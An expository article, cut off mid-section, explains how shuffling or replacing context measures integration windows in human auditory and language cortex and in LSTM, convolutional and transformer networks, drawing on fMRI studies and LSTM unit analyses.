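# Measuring how much context language and audio networks integrate by shuffling it

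## What an integration window is and how shuffling reveals it

An integration window is the stretch of input where changes noticeably alter a response. Changes outside it have little effect. The input can be text or sound, and the response can come from a neuron, a whole brain region, or one number inside an artificial neural network. In *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information*, Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues (2025) give the example of a neuron with a window of 100 milliseconds. When the animal hears any sound at least that long, there will be a moment when the neuron's response doesn't depend on which sounds came before or after.

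The idea comes from neuroscience. In 2011 Lerner, Honey and colleagues, in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, defined the temporal receptive window of a patch of cortex by how far back in time a sight or sound can lie and still influence what the patch does now. They estimated it by playing people a story cut into pieces and shuffled. Researchers have since applied the approach to language and speech networks, where they can shuffle as much input as they like and record every internal value.

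Speech and text have structure at several scales. A phoneme (a single speech sound) lasts tens of milliseconds, a word lasts hundreds, and a verb may have to agree with a subject ten words earlier. A response that depends only on the last two words can't carry information about that subject. The length of the integration window therefore limits what a response can represent, but it doesn't determine what the response represents within that limit.

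### Units and layers

A language network first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then transforms that list through a series of layers, and each number that a layer produces is called a unit. The network computes each unit's value at every token (or, for sound, at every moment), so a unit's response to a passage is a series with one value per token. *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows* (Skrill and Norman-Haignere, 2023) studies GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 768 units each, so it produces 9,216 such series for any passage.

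Each unit has its own window. The window researchers report for a layer is a summary, such as the median over its units or a correlation over the whole layer at once. Many researchers report a layer gradient, meaning that windows lengthen from early layers to late ones.

### How far three kinds of network can reach

The architecture fixes how far back a unit could possibly depend on its input, before any training.

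A recurrent network reads one word at a time. At each step it combines the new word with its hidden state, a list of numbers left over from the step before, and the result becomes the new hidden state. This design sets no limit on reach: the first word of a novel went into the state, and some trace of it might in principle still be there at the end. But the trace has to survive every step on the way, and *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that the number of steps between two words grows with their distance. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with an extra store, the cell state, that makes survival easier. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives its update rule, which for one component of the cell state is

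cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

gₜ is the new material, which the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes at every step. A stored value falls by half after about seven words if the forget gate stays at 0.9, and after about 69 words if it stays at 0.99. Each unit has its own gates, so one unit can hold a value for a whole sentence while another in the same layer overwrites its value at every word.

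Each unit in a convolutional network can be affected only by a limited stretch of the input. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring inputs, say three successive slices of sound, and the layer uses the same small set of weights (the kernel) at every position in the recording. A unit in the second layer does the same with three neighbouring outputs of the first, so it depends on five slices, and a unit in the third layer depends on seven. With n layers and kernels of width k, a unit in the last layer depends on a stretch of n(k−1)+1 inputs, or more if some layers skip inputs. This stretch grows with depth because of the architecture alone, which is one reason experimenters like to repeat their measurements on an untrained control, the same network with random weights.

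A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, draws on earlier positions directly instead of passing information along step by step. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the current position with every earlier one, assigns each a weight, and adds up their information in proportion to the weights. Even in the first layer, a word a thousand positions back is as directly available as the last one, so a transformer's reach by design doesn't grow with depth. Models that generate text must mask out all later words. Transformers without the mask can also depend on what comes afterwards, so their windows extend in both directions.

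Transformers also have residual connections, which means that a layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) writes a layer as two such additions:

after attention = input + attention(this and earlier positions)

output = after attention + MLP(after attention)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately, so only the attention term brings in other words. Each layer adds its output to the current word's own numbers, which carries them through to later layers. A unit in a late layer may therefore still respond mostly to the current word, even though it has access to the whole text.

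### Reach by design and reach in use

*Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) distinguishes the context a model can access by design from the effective context, the part it actually uses. The integration window measures how far the context a model uses extends. This can be much shorter than the context available to it, and in convolutional networks the gap can appear without any training.

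In a stack of three convolutional layers with kernels of width three and all weights equal, seven inputs can affect a unit at the top, through 27 paths. Seven paths start at the central input and only one at each edge, so a change at the edge has a seventh of the effect of a change in the middle. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that as layers are added, the influence takes on a bell shape whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. By their formula, 21 inputs can affect a unit after ten layers with kernels of width three, and the bell has a standard deviation of about 2.6 inputs. After forty layers, 81 inputs can affect a unit, but the standard deviation has only doubled. The derivation assumes simplified linear networks, but simulations with a common nonlinearity gave similar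 results. Luo and colleagues also report that residual connections make the effective receptive field smaller, and that training makes it larger in some image networks.

Early evidence for LSTMs came from tests of prediction. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave a trained LSTM language model only the last n tokens before each word it had to predict. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, came within about 1% of the value with unlimited context once n reached 150 tokens on newspaper text and 250 on Wikipedia. Although an LSTM's design sets no limit on context, this one used only roughly 200 tokens. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference to the predictions, but replacing them with random text did. Beyond 50 tokens, the model still used which words had occurred but not their order, so the same network has at least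 two context lengths, one for word order and a longer one for word identity.

It wasn't clear in advance that transformers would have an integration window. Skrill and Norman-Haignere note that attention could in principle weight the entire input evenly. A word 500 positions away would then matter as much as one five positions away.

### A unit that averages three words

The reasoning behind shuffling is easiest to follow with a unit whose responses can be worked out by hand. Each word has a number, such as its length in letters, and the unit's response at each word is the average of that word's number and the previous two. Its window is therefore three words. Suppose an experimenter doesn't know this and can only feed in text and record the responses.

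The experimenter records the responses to the intact text, cuts the text into blocks of L words, shuffles the blocks and records again. The experimenter then compares the response to each word in the shuffled text with the response to the same word in the intact text. From the third word of a block onward, all three words in the average lie inside the block, so the shuffle moved them together and the response is unchanged. At the first two words, the average includes words from the preceding block, which is now a different one, so the response changes.

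So L−2 out of every L positions keep their old response. That is a third of them for blocks of 3 words, 0.8 for blocks of 10 and 0.93 for blocks of 30. For a unit that averages W words the share is (L−W+1)/L, or zero if the block is shorter than the window:

| Words in the average | Blocks of 3 | Blocks of 10 | Blocks of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

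The unit with the one-word window never changes, however fine the shuffle, while the unit with the twenty-word window changes everywhere until the blocks get longer than about a sentence. An experimenter who tries several block lengths can tell the three units apart without knowing that they compute averages. The shares would be the same if the units took the longest word or did anything else with the words in their windows.

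Researchers usually correlate the two recordings rather than count unchanged positions, and a correlation includes partial matches. At the second word of a block, two of the three averaged words are unchanged, and at the first word, one is. If word lengths were independent, the correlation over all positions would be (L−1)/L for blocks of two words or more, which is 0.67 at L = 3. These partial matches affect the result when researchers reduce a curve to a single window length. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) uses the block length at which the correlation has dropped to half its maximum. By that rule, the averaging unit would have a window of two words, although it averages three. In real networks, a word's influence mostly fades gradually instead of stopping abruptly, so there is no single true length to recover, and every published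 window depends somewhat on its threshold.

The experiments use four manipulations. Block scrambling cuts the input into blocks of one size, such as words, sentences or 100 milliseconds of sound, and shuffles them. Context replacement keeps a passage fixed and replaces what came before it, as Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) did in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*. The third manipulation places the same segment of sound in two different surroundings to find the shortest segment that can produce the same response in both. Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani used it in *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems*. A word swap replaces a single word and measures how the change in later responses shrinks with distance from it. For the averaging unit, the swap would change only three responses.

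Chien and colleagues reason that the current input is identical in both conditions of their version, so any difference in the response must come from the context. The same inference works for a shuffled block with the averaging unit.

### Why measure the response and not the prediction

Khandelwal and colleagues' test is simple and measures something people care about, whether the context helps, but it gives one figure for the entire network. The 200 tokens could mean that all units use a modest amount of context or that a handful use a very large amount, and the prediction score doesn't distinguish between the two. Chien and colleagues wanted to know which, because earlier work on the same LSTM had found only a few units that encoded whether a distant subject was singular or plural. To find out, they needed to measure every unit.

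Scores can also level off while the internal activity is still changing. Meng and colleagues limited how much sound HuBERT, a speech transformer, could use, and trained a simple classifier to identify phonemes from its layers' outputs. The classifier's error rate was about as good with a 2-second window as with the full recording, but the outputs kept changing until the window reached about 4 seconds. Meng and colleagues also warn that a model given access to more context may improve for a reason other than the added context. Brain regions have no prediction score, so comparing cortex with a network requires comparing their responses.

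A measure of change inside a network also counts changes that have no effect on what the network does later. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) estimated how important each position in the text is for the prediction, layer by layer, in four transformers. All layers gave most importance to recent words, and the peak got sharper with depth, which looks like the reverse of windows lengthening with depth. The profiles hardly differed between natural text and text with its words scrambled. These results may still be compatible with longer windows in later layers, because late units could respond to distant words that seldom matter for predicting the next word. A long window in a late layer therefore shows that distant words change the layer's activity, but separate evidence is needed to show that they matter for the output.

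If windows lengthen with depth, the layers may be performing hierarchical composition. Each layer would then combine the smaller units represented below it into larger ones, such as phrases and sentences, and the result would depend on how the smaller units were arranged. But longer windows could also mean only that deeper layers gather more material from farther away.

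## Scrambled films and stories in human cortex

When Uri Hasson began his PhD in 1999, brain-imaging researchers mostly studied vision with isolated pictures. In many of his own experiments, people saw faces, objects and houses for half a second each, and he averaged the responses to all pictures of a kind. Hasson (2025), in *Uncovering a Timescale Hierarchy by Studying the Brain in a Natural Context*, points out that such averaging removes the effect of what came before each picture, so it can't reveal an integration window. For the last project of his PhD, he scanned people while they freely watched 30 minutes of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. He expected the responses to vary a lot between viewers, but in much of the cortex, activity at a given spot rose and fell at the same times in everyone, even in parietal and frontal areas far from sensory regions.

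As a postdoc he worked with Nava Rubin and David Heeger on how past events shape these responses, and they began cutting films into pieces.

### Inter-subject correlation

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a delay of about five seconds and blurs it over time. During a film or a story, fMRI records a long, irregular curve for every voxel, a box of brain tissue a few millimetres across. No theory predicts these curves in advance, so inter-subject correlation uses other people's responses as the prediction.

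Lerner and colleagues computed it for each voxel by correlating one listener's curve with the average of all the other listeners' curves at the same location. They repeated this for every listener and averaged the results. Daydreams, breathing and scanner noise differ from person to person, so a high correlation should reflect the sound they all hear.

A simple model shows what this number measures. Suppose each listener's curve is the sum of a part that all listeners share, with variance S, and a private part, with variance P. If the private parts are independent, then with N listeners the expected correlation is

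S / √((S + P)(S + P/(N−1)))

With 11 listeners and a curve whose variance is half shared and half private, this gives a correlation of 0.67. If the shared part shrinks to a tenth of the variance and the private part makes up the rest, the correlation drops to 0.23, although the curve fluctuates as much as before. Lerner and colleagues saw this pattern. Scrambling made the responses of some regions much less alike across listeners, but the size of the fluctuations was the same in every condition and every region they examined, so measuring only how active a region was would have missed the effect.

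Two unrelated slow curves can also correlate by chance. To find out how often, Lerner and colleagues made 1,000 artificial curves per voxel with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations as the real ones but random timing. They called a voxel's response reliable if its correlation was unusually high compared with those the artificial curves produced, after correcting for testing many voxels.

### Silent films in pieces

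In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex*, Hasson, Yang and colleagues (2008) showed people silent films forward, backward, or cut into pieces and shuffled. The scrambling experiments used two films by Charlie Chaplin, according to the blog OnFiction (2009). The pieces lasted about 36 seconds (8 to 10 shots), 12 seconds (3 or 4 shots) or 4 seconds (a single shot).

Responses in early visual areas and in an area that responds to motion were equally reliable in all conditions. Other regions responded reliably to the intact film but lost reliability when its order was disrupted. In *The Arrow of Time*, a commentary on the experiment, Carvalho and Kriegeskorte (2008) describe two groups of these regions. The superior temporal sulcus and the precuneus (a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) needed about 12 seconds of intact order to respond reliably. The posterior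 lateral sulcus, the frontal eye field and the temporoparietal junction (where the temporal and parietal lobes meet) needed about 36 seconds.

Hasson and colleagues also time-reversed the responses to the backward film and compared them with the responses to the forward film. If a region responds only to the current image, the two should match. As expected, they matched less well in regions that had responded less reliably to the backward film. But Carvalho and Kriegeskorte noticed that they also tended to match less well than the responses to two backward showings matched each other, even in primary visual cortex. So the backward responses probably differed from the forward ones in content as well as reliability. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte suggest that neurons might be tuned to sequences that never happen in reverse, but that a simpler process that accumulates evidence over time could also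 produce the mismatch.

The paper went through more than ten rounds of revision because some reviewers objected to giving up control over the stimulus. The follow-up, which used a spoken story, passed review much more easily.

### A story cut into words, sentences and paragraphs

Lerner and colleagues used a recording of a man telling a seven-minute true story to a live audience. They marked the word, sentence and paragraph boundaries by hand, then made three scrambled versions by shuffling the 608 words (about 0.7 seconds each), the 69 sentences (about 8 seconds each) or the 11 paragraphs (about 38 seconds each). They also played the intact story and the whole recording backward. Fifteen people took part, seven of them in all five conditions, and each condition had data from 11 listeners.

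A separate 15-minute story helped to choose the regions, so that the researchers didn't select regions and test them on the same data. Listeners' responses were reliable in these conditions:

| Region | Backward | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled | Paragraphs shuffled | Intact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early auditory cortex | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Superior temporal gyrus, next to auditory cortex | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
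| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Temporoparietal junction and precuneus | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | no | no | no | no | yes |

The regions in the table are samples from a gradual transition. The researchers looked at every voxel on the path from auditory cortex to the temporoparietal junction and found no sharp steps. The map also partly overlapped with the earlier one for silent films, mostly at the border of the temporal and parietal lobes. Areas there seem to need long stretches of coherent input whether the story is seen or heard.

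A voxel's label was the finest level of scrambling at which its responses were still reliable, so the label gives only a range for the voxel's integration window. A voxel labelled "sentence" responds reliably when the pieces last 8 seconds but not when they last 0.7 seconds, so its window could be two seconds or seven. For early auditory cortex, this method gives only an upper limit, and windows there were measured only in later experiments with much shorter sound segments.

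The label also depends on the threshold. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* uses a fixed threshold, counting a voxel as reliable if its inter-subject correlation is above 0.2. With a significance test like Lerner and colleagues', weaker correlations pass as the number of listeners grows, so some voxels would get a shorter window just because more people took part.

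Duration and linguistic unit size are also hard to separate in this design, because longer pieces are larger linguistic units. Lerner and colleagues expected integration windows to depend more on the amount of information than on duration, since people can still follow a sentence spoken at a third of the normal speed. They used only one speaking rate, so their data can't settle the question.

### Reliable responses and unchanged responses

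Inter-subject correlation compares people who hear the same version. Measuring the averaging unit's window in the previous section required comparing its responses to the same word in the shuffled and intact text. The two comparisons can give completely different results. If eleven copies of the unit receive the same scrambled story, they produce the same curve, whether they all average one word or all average twenty. The correlation between them is 1 at every block length, so inter-subject correlation can't distinguish a one-word window from a twenty-word window.

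So a long window can't by itself explain why listeners' responses stop agreeing when the context stops making sense. Perhaps each listener tries to connect the fragments differently. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte suggest that higher regions may disengage from the outside world and follow their own internal dynamics, which would fit how active these regions stay.

Lerner and colleagues also compared the responses to the scrambled and intact stories directly. They cut the averaged response to the sentence-scrambled story into one piece per sentence, put the pieces back in the original order, and correlated the result with the response to the intact story. They did the same with paragraphs, and for the backward story they reversed the response before comparing it. If a region's window is no longer than a sentence, its response to a sentence should be about the same wherever the sentence occurs.

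In early auditory cortex, all the reordered responses matched the response to the intact story. In the posterior superior temporal gyrus, the reordered responses matched for both sentences and paragraphs. At the temporoparietal junction and in the precuneus, they matched only for paragraphs. In the medial prefrontal cortex, none of them matched, so its response to a paragraph seems to depend on the paragraphs around it.

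This is better evidence for integration windows than the reliability map, because it shows that the same sound gets a different response when it's moved to a different place in the story. It's also coarser, because the blood signal is too slow for single words. The researchers therefore left out the word-scrambled story and every sentence shorter than 6 seconds, which removed 46% of the sentences. This test also isn't independent of the reliability map. If a region's response to scrambled sentences is mostly specific to each listener, the average over listeners will match the intact response poorly, whatever the reason the listeners differ.

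Hasson describes a similar result from electrodes inside the skull, whose recordings don't have the delay of the blood signal. People watched a film that was intact, coarsely scrambled or finely scrambled. Early auditory areas responded reliably to all three versions, while areas such as the lateral prefrontal cortex responded much more reliably to the intact and coarsely scrambled versions than to the finely scrambled one.

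### Changing a third of the words

Scrambled stories are hard to follow, so an experiment in which everybody hears a coherent story is useful. In *Amplification of local changes along the timescale processing hierarchy*, Yeshurun, Nguyen and Hasson (2017) wrote two stories with the same grammatical structure but changed about 34% of the words, or two to three per sentence, which produced different plots. For instance, "he" became "she" and "sobbing" became "laughing". One group of 18 people heard the first story and another group of 18 heard the second. Both groups answered more than 90% of the comprehension questions correctly.

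Yeshurun and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups' response curves at each of 7,591 voxels that responded reliably to both stories, then sorted the voxels by that distance into five equal bins. The smallest differences were mostly in and around auditory cortex. The largest were in regions such as the precuneus, the angular gyrus and the prefrontal cortex, where Lerner and colleagues had found long windows. The average correlation between the groups was 0.51 in the bin with the smallest differences and 0.35 in the bin with the largest. The researchers divided the stories into 12 scenes, and the order of the bins was the same in 11 of them.

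They also estimated each voxel's window from a different story, by measuring how much less reliable the voxel's response became when that story's words were scrambled. Voxels with longer estimated windows showed larger differences between the two stories. The correlation was 0.43, so the estimated window accounts for only about 18% of the variation in this difference across voxels.

A third group of 18 people heard two control stories. In one, synonyms replaced about the same share of words and the plot stayed the same ("sobbing" became "weeping", and "he" sometimes became "Martin"). Differences from the original no longer grew towards the long-window regions and were slightly larger in the short-window ones, where the sound of a word matters most. In the other control story, the words within each sentence were in random order. The distance from the intact story was about equal in all regions,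 but the responses to the scrambled story weren't reliable, so this distance is weak evidence about integration.

Yeshurun and colleagues conclude that small changes accumulate along the hierarchy into a large difference between narratives. The synonym control rules out sound as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the meaning of the plot from the meaning of single words, because synonyms preserve both. A region that responded only to the meaning of each word, with no memory, would also react differently to "laughing" and "sobbing" and about equally to "sobbing" and "weeping". The scrambled stories are better evidence against this alternative, because shuffling the words preserves their individual meanings, yet the long-window regions stop responding reliably.

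The experiment also doesn't measure the length of the window. Because nearly every sentence contains changes, the difference at any moment combines the effects of the current word and all the earlier ones. Measuring how far the effect of a change reaches would require swapping a single word, which is easy to do in a network but impractical in a scanner.

### Do the language regions differ from one another?

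Researchers in this debate agree that auditory cortex has shorter windows than the temporoparietal junction, but they disagree about the regions in between, the frontal and temporal areas that respond specifically to language. Lerner and colleagues found several timescales in these regions. Some areas seemed to handle words and grammar within a sentence, and the back of the supramarginal gyrus, part of the classical language network, was sensitive to paragraphs.

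Blank and Fedorenko (2020) reported *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*. Ling, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *Exploring Temporal Sensitivity in the Brain Using Multi-timescale Language Models*, summarise the paper as arguing that the left frontal and temporal language regions don't distinguish timescales longer than a sentence and don't form separate stages of the hierarchy. In a 2021 talk at MIT, *Temporal Receptive Windows in the Language Network*, Kean contrasted this result with Lerner and colleagues' map. If Blank and Fedorenko are right, the language network may be one step in the hierarchy, with auditory cortex below it and the regions that follow whole narratives above it.

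How researchers locate the regions could matter here. Lerner and colleagues aligned all the brains to common coordinates and compared the same location across listeners. But that location may fall in a language region in one person and in a neighbouring region in another, in which case averaging can make a sharp border look like a gradual slope. Lerner and colleagues found the same layout in each of seven individual listeners, but they made each map by comparing that person with the average of the others, still in common coordinates.

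Fedorenko's group often locates the language regions separately in each person. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) had participants read sentences and lists of made-up words. Within each of several broad areas, the researchers kept the 10% of voxels that responded most selectively to the sentences.

In *Neural populations in the language network differ in the size of their temporal receptive windows*, Regev and colleagues (2024) used recordings from inside the skull and found that populations differ in window size. This is compatible with finding no difference between regions, because each region contains many populations. Suppose, for illustration, that half the populations in every language region have a window of one word and the other half a window of six. The average response then has the same mixture of timescales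 in every region, so comparing regions shows no difference. Comparing electrodes that each pick up mostly one kind of population or the other does show a difference.

Both results can therefore be right if the mixture of short and long windows is similar from region to region. If the short windows were mainly in the temporal lobe and the long ones mainly in the frontal lobe, comparing the regions should have revealed the difference, unless it was too small for the scanner to detect.

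### What else scrambling changes

Shuffling the words of a story removes context, but it probably also leaves listeners unable to follow the plot, less interested, and less able to predict what comes next. Each of these other effects could change the responses even if an integration window played no part.

Scrambling makes a story harder to understand. In Yeshurun and colleagues' experiment, listeners who heard the story with the words scrambled within each sentence answered 71% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Comprehension may also decline unevenly as the pieces get shorter. Fairhall, Albi and Melcher (2014), in *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences*, scrambled film clips at several timescales and found that the difficulty of following them changed abruptly when the pieces were 2 to 3 seconds long. Low-level visual properties didn't account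 for that change. A region could therefore appear to have a window of a few seconds simply because its responses became unreliable whenever people lost track of the film.

Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that people recognise individual words slightly less well in a scrambled list. They argue that this can't produce the whole graded map, which depends on all five conditions. That seems right for the regions that distinguish scrambled sentences from scrambled paragraphs, since both versions keep the words within each sentence in order. The argument is weaker for the areas next to auditory cortex, whose place on the map depends more on the word-scrambled story.

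Differences in attention are harder to rule out. Lerner and colleagues used a simple questionnaire at the end of the session to check that people had listened. The fluctuations stayed the same size, which suggests that the higher regions didn't just switch off. But if listeners' attention wandered at different times, the correlation would fall even though the size of the fluctuations stayed the same. Carvalho and Kriegeskorte suggest that viewers in the film experiment may have worked harder to understand the disordered versions, and that the surprisingly long window of the frontal eye field could reflect how often viewers had to redirect their attention. Film viewers must also find the point of interest again after every cut, a problem that a story heard through headphones avoids.

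A general loss of attention would probably affect all the higher regions together, but in Lerner and colleagues' results, the posterior superior temporal gyrus still responded reliably to shuffled sentences when the temporoparietal junction no longer did. To attribute this to attention, we would have to explain why regions with longer supposed windows also need more attention. A loss of attention also doesn't easily explain why the reordered responses matched those to the intact story in some regions, because a match means that the response stayed the same without the plot.

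These experiments did not control for predictability. Shuffling the words makes each word harder to predict, which will change the response of any region that responds to surprise. Lerner and colleagues suggest that regions with longer windows may predict further ahead, but they leave the relationship between window length and prediction to future work. A response to surprise could still involve integrating context, since a prediction that uses the last ten words requires some trace of them. But the response would then represent how unexpected the current word is, and perhaps nothing about the sentence it belongs to.

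Even an effect on the response itself can be hard to interpret. Mollica and colleagues found that language regions respond as strongly to sentences with a few neighbouring words swapped as to normal sentences.

Context replacement reduces these problems because the passage itself stays coherent. Chien and Honey (2020), in *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, measured how long responses to the same passage take to align after different contexts. In some higher regions, alignment took more than ten seconds.

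## Replacing the earlier context in LSTM language models

Listeners in *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex* heard a spoken story either in its original order or in shuffled segments of about 20 seconds. Chien and Honey had data from 31 people for each version. Each segment was the same recording in both versions but came after a different segment, so the two groups began it with different contexts. By the end of the segment, both groups had just heard the same 20 seconds or so of speech.

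At each time point, Chien and Honey correlated the pattern of activity across a region's voxels in one listener with the average pattern in the other group. The correlation began near zero and rose as the segment went on. They fitted an S-shaped curve to it and defined the region's alignment time as the time at which the curve reached half its maximum. Alignment times ranged from about 4 seconds in early auditory cortex to 10 seconds or more in some higher regions.

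The delay in the blood signal explains part of the slow start, but that delay differs by only one or two seconds between regions, while the alignment times differed by about eight seconds.

Chien and Honey also tested the attention explanation by turning it into a model with no memory, in which people engage less with a scrambled story and their responses get noisier, most of all in higher regions. This model reproduces the basic pattern that Lerner and colleagues found with scrambled stories. However, it predicts that the two groups' responses align equally early in every region, but in the experiment the higher regions aligned later. Attention may still have had some effect, since responses at the temporoparietal junction were more alike among people who heard the intact story.

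The map has an upper limit because the analysis covered only the first 16 seconds of each segment. It also covers only 70 of 400 regions, partly because a region had to respond reliably to the scrambled story to be included. That requirement probably removed some of the regions with the longest windows.

### Why a linear integrator doesn't fit

The simplest model of a region with an integration window is a linear integrator, which at each step keeps a fixed share of its old state and adds the new input:

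context(t+1) = ρ · context(t) + β · input(t)

The number ρ is between 0 and 1, and a region with a larger ρ has a longer window. Setting β = √(1−ρ²) keeps the size of the state constant on average.

Chien and Honey proved that such a region must forget an old context exactly as fast as it aligns to a new one. If two copies of the region start in unrelated states and then receive the same input, their correlation after t steps is 1 − ρ²ᵗ. If they instead start in the same state and receive unrelated inputs, they share only what remains of the starting state, and their correlation is ρ²ᵗ. The two correlations add to 1, so they cross 0.5 at the same step. This takes about 3.3 steps if ρ is 0.9 and about 11.4 steps if ρ is 0.97.

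The shuffled story also contained the reverse case, where the groups heard different segments after the same one. This let Chien and Honey measure a separation time, which is how long the responses take to diverge. Alignment and separation times had a correlation of 0.99 in simulations of stacked linear integrators, but −0.13 across the 60 cortical regions where they could measure both. Regions that took 10 seconds to align lost the shared context about as quickly as regions that took 4. This is further evidence against the blood signal as the explanation, since a slow blood response would lengthen both times and make them correlate.

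So the share of old context that a region keeps seems to vary from moment to moment. In Chien and Honey's own model, each of three stacked levels compresses its current context and its new input into one joint summary, then tries to reconstruct both from the summary. The reconstruction error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the surprise α. The next context is a weighted mixture:

new context = τ/(τ+α) · summary + α/(τ+α) · input

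τ is fixed for each level, at 0.2 for the lowest and 0.8 for the highest. In a familiar sequence, α might be 0.1, and the highest level then gives 89% of the weight to the summary, which contains the old context. When the story jumps to an unrelated segment, α can approach 1 and the summary's weight drops to about 44%. At the lowest level, it drops from 67% to 17%. Surprise also controls what each level passes up to the next. Among the variants that Chien and Honey tried, only models with some form of gating could explain the data.

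But surprise may not be necessary. In *Narrative event segmentation in the cortical reservoir*, Dominey (2021) fed the words of the same story to a recurrent network with fixed random connections and no surprise gate. Its units varied widely in alignment time, but the fast-aligning and slow-aligning groups all lost the shared context at the same speed. Across units, the correlation between alignment time and the time taken to lose the shared context was −0.004.

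Dominey also found that even a linear integrator forgets abruptly and aligns slowly if one measures the difference between two copies' activity. With ρ at 0.9 and random inputs, the typical difference takes about 6.6 steps to halve after the inputs become the same, but only 1.4 steps to reach half its maximum after they become different. Both times grow by the same factor as ρ increases, so they would still correlate across regions with different values of ρ. The evidence against linear integration in cortex is therefore that the two times don't correlate across regions, since fast forgetting alone wouldn't be enough.

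### Seventy-seven sentences from *Anna Karenina*

An LSTM already has gates that can change how much earlier information it keeps at each word. Chien and colleagues applied context replacement to an LSTM that another group had trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word and released in 2018. It has two layers of 650 units. The network is small, and transformers have since replaced LSTMs in large language models.

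The researchers chose 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina* and split each at a comma followed by "and". The context before the split had more than 10 words, and the shared passage after it had more than 25. Because the network had never been trained on novels, they used only sentences that it predicted reasonably well. Then they replaced each context with 30 random segments from elsewhere in the book.

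The first analysis compared whole layers by correlating all the cell states of a layer between the original and replaced conditions. The correlation was near zero while the contexts differed and rose once the shared passage began. It rose more slowly in the second layer than in the first, which is a gradient across layers, though there were only two.

For single units, they measured the average absolute difference in activity between the two conditions at each word of the shared passage. They fitted this formula to the resulting curve:

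Y(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x−x₀))) + d

Here x is the number of words into the shared passage, x₀ is the midpoint of the fall, k sets its steepness, L sets its height, and d is the difference that remains in the long run. The unit's timescale is the number of words until the curve falls to (Y(0) − Y(24))/2, rounded to a whole word. If a unit's difference starts at 0.8 and is 0.1 at word 24, its timescale is the number of words until the curve falls to 0.35. This is below the true halfway level of 0.45 because the published formula halves the size of the drop. The two levels are the same only if the difference has disappeared by word 24.

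These timescales aren't directly comparable with the alignment times in cortex, because they are measured in words instead of seconds and are defined differently. In a linear integrator, the difference in a unit's activity takes exactly twice as long to halve as the pattern correlation takes to reach 0.5.

### A few units with long timescales

Chien and colleagues could measure timescales for 635 of the 650 units in the second layer. About 70% had timescales under 3 words, so the earlier context had little effect on them soon after the shared passage began. About 13% (some 80 units) had timescales over 7 words. In a few of these, a large difference remained after more than 20 words of identical input.

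They found a similar distribution in a second, three-layer LSTM that reads one character at a time. More than 63% of the units in its top layer had timescales under 3 characters, and fewer than 15% had timescales over 10. The longest timescale was 50 characters, or about 11 words at the novel's average word length.

Some units in the word-level LSTM already had known functions. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) found that two "number units" carry most of the information about whether a distant subject is singular or plural. Other "syntax" units, which track grammatical structure, partly control them. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reported that the activity of one syntax unit followed the dependency between the main subject and its verb in various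 kinds of sentence. The context-replacement method, which uses no grammatical information, gave this unit a timescale of about 7 words and ranked it 64th out of 635, roughly in the top tenth.

The number units had timescales of only about 3 words, which is surprising for units that carry information over long distances. The location of the split, after a comma and "and", may explain this. By that point, the verb of the old subject has usually appeared, and a new clause often begins with its own subject. A unit that discards the subject's number once the verb arrives will then seem to have a short timescale, even if it would have kept the number for ten words in the middle of a clause.

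To test how much the split point matters, Chien and colleagues also split Wikipedia sentences after the 15th word, wherever that fell. The resulting timescales correlated at 0.83 with those measured at "and", but several units' timescales were clearly longer or shorter. When they repeated the original procedure on 500 Wikipedia sentences, the timescales correlated at 0.82 with those from the novel. The ranking of the units therefore seems fairly stable across texts, although a single unit's timescale can depend on where the sentence is split.

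The experiments didn't include an untrained network, so it's unclear how much of the layer gradient is due to training. Stacking layers can lengthen windows even without training, because the second layer receives input that the first has already mixed with earlier words. The researchers did examine a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, after about 10 of 30 rounds of training. This was the closest they came to an untrained control. The GRU's second layer was already more sensitive to context than its first, but the network had fewer units with long timescales than the fully trained version, which suggests that these units develop during training.

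### Contexts that end with a full stop

A timescale in words may suggest that a unit keeps its context for a fixed number of words. To test this, Chien and colleagues took 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel and replaced the first sentence of each pair. The split between the replaced text and the unchanged text now fell at a full stop.

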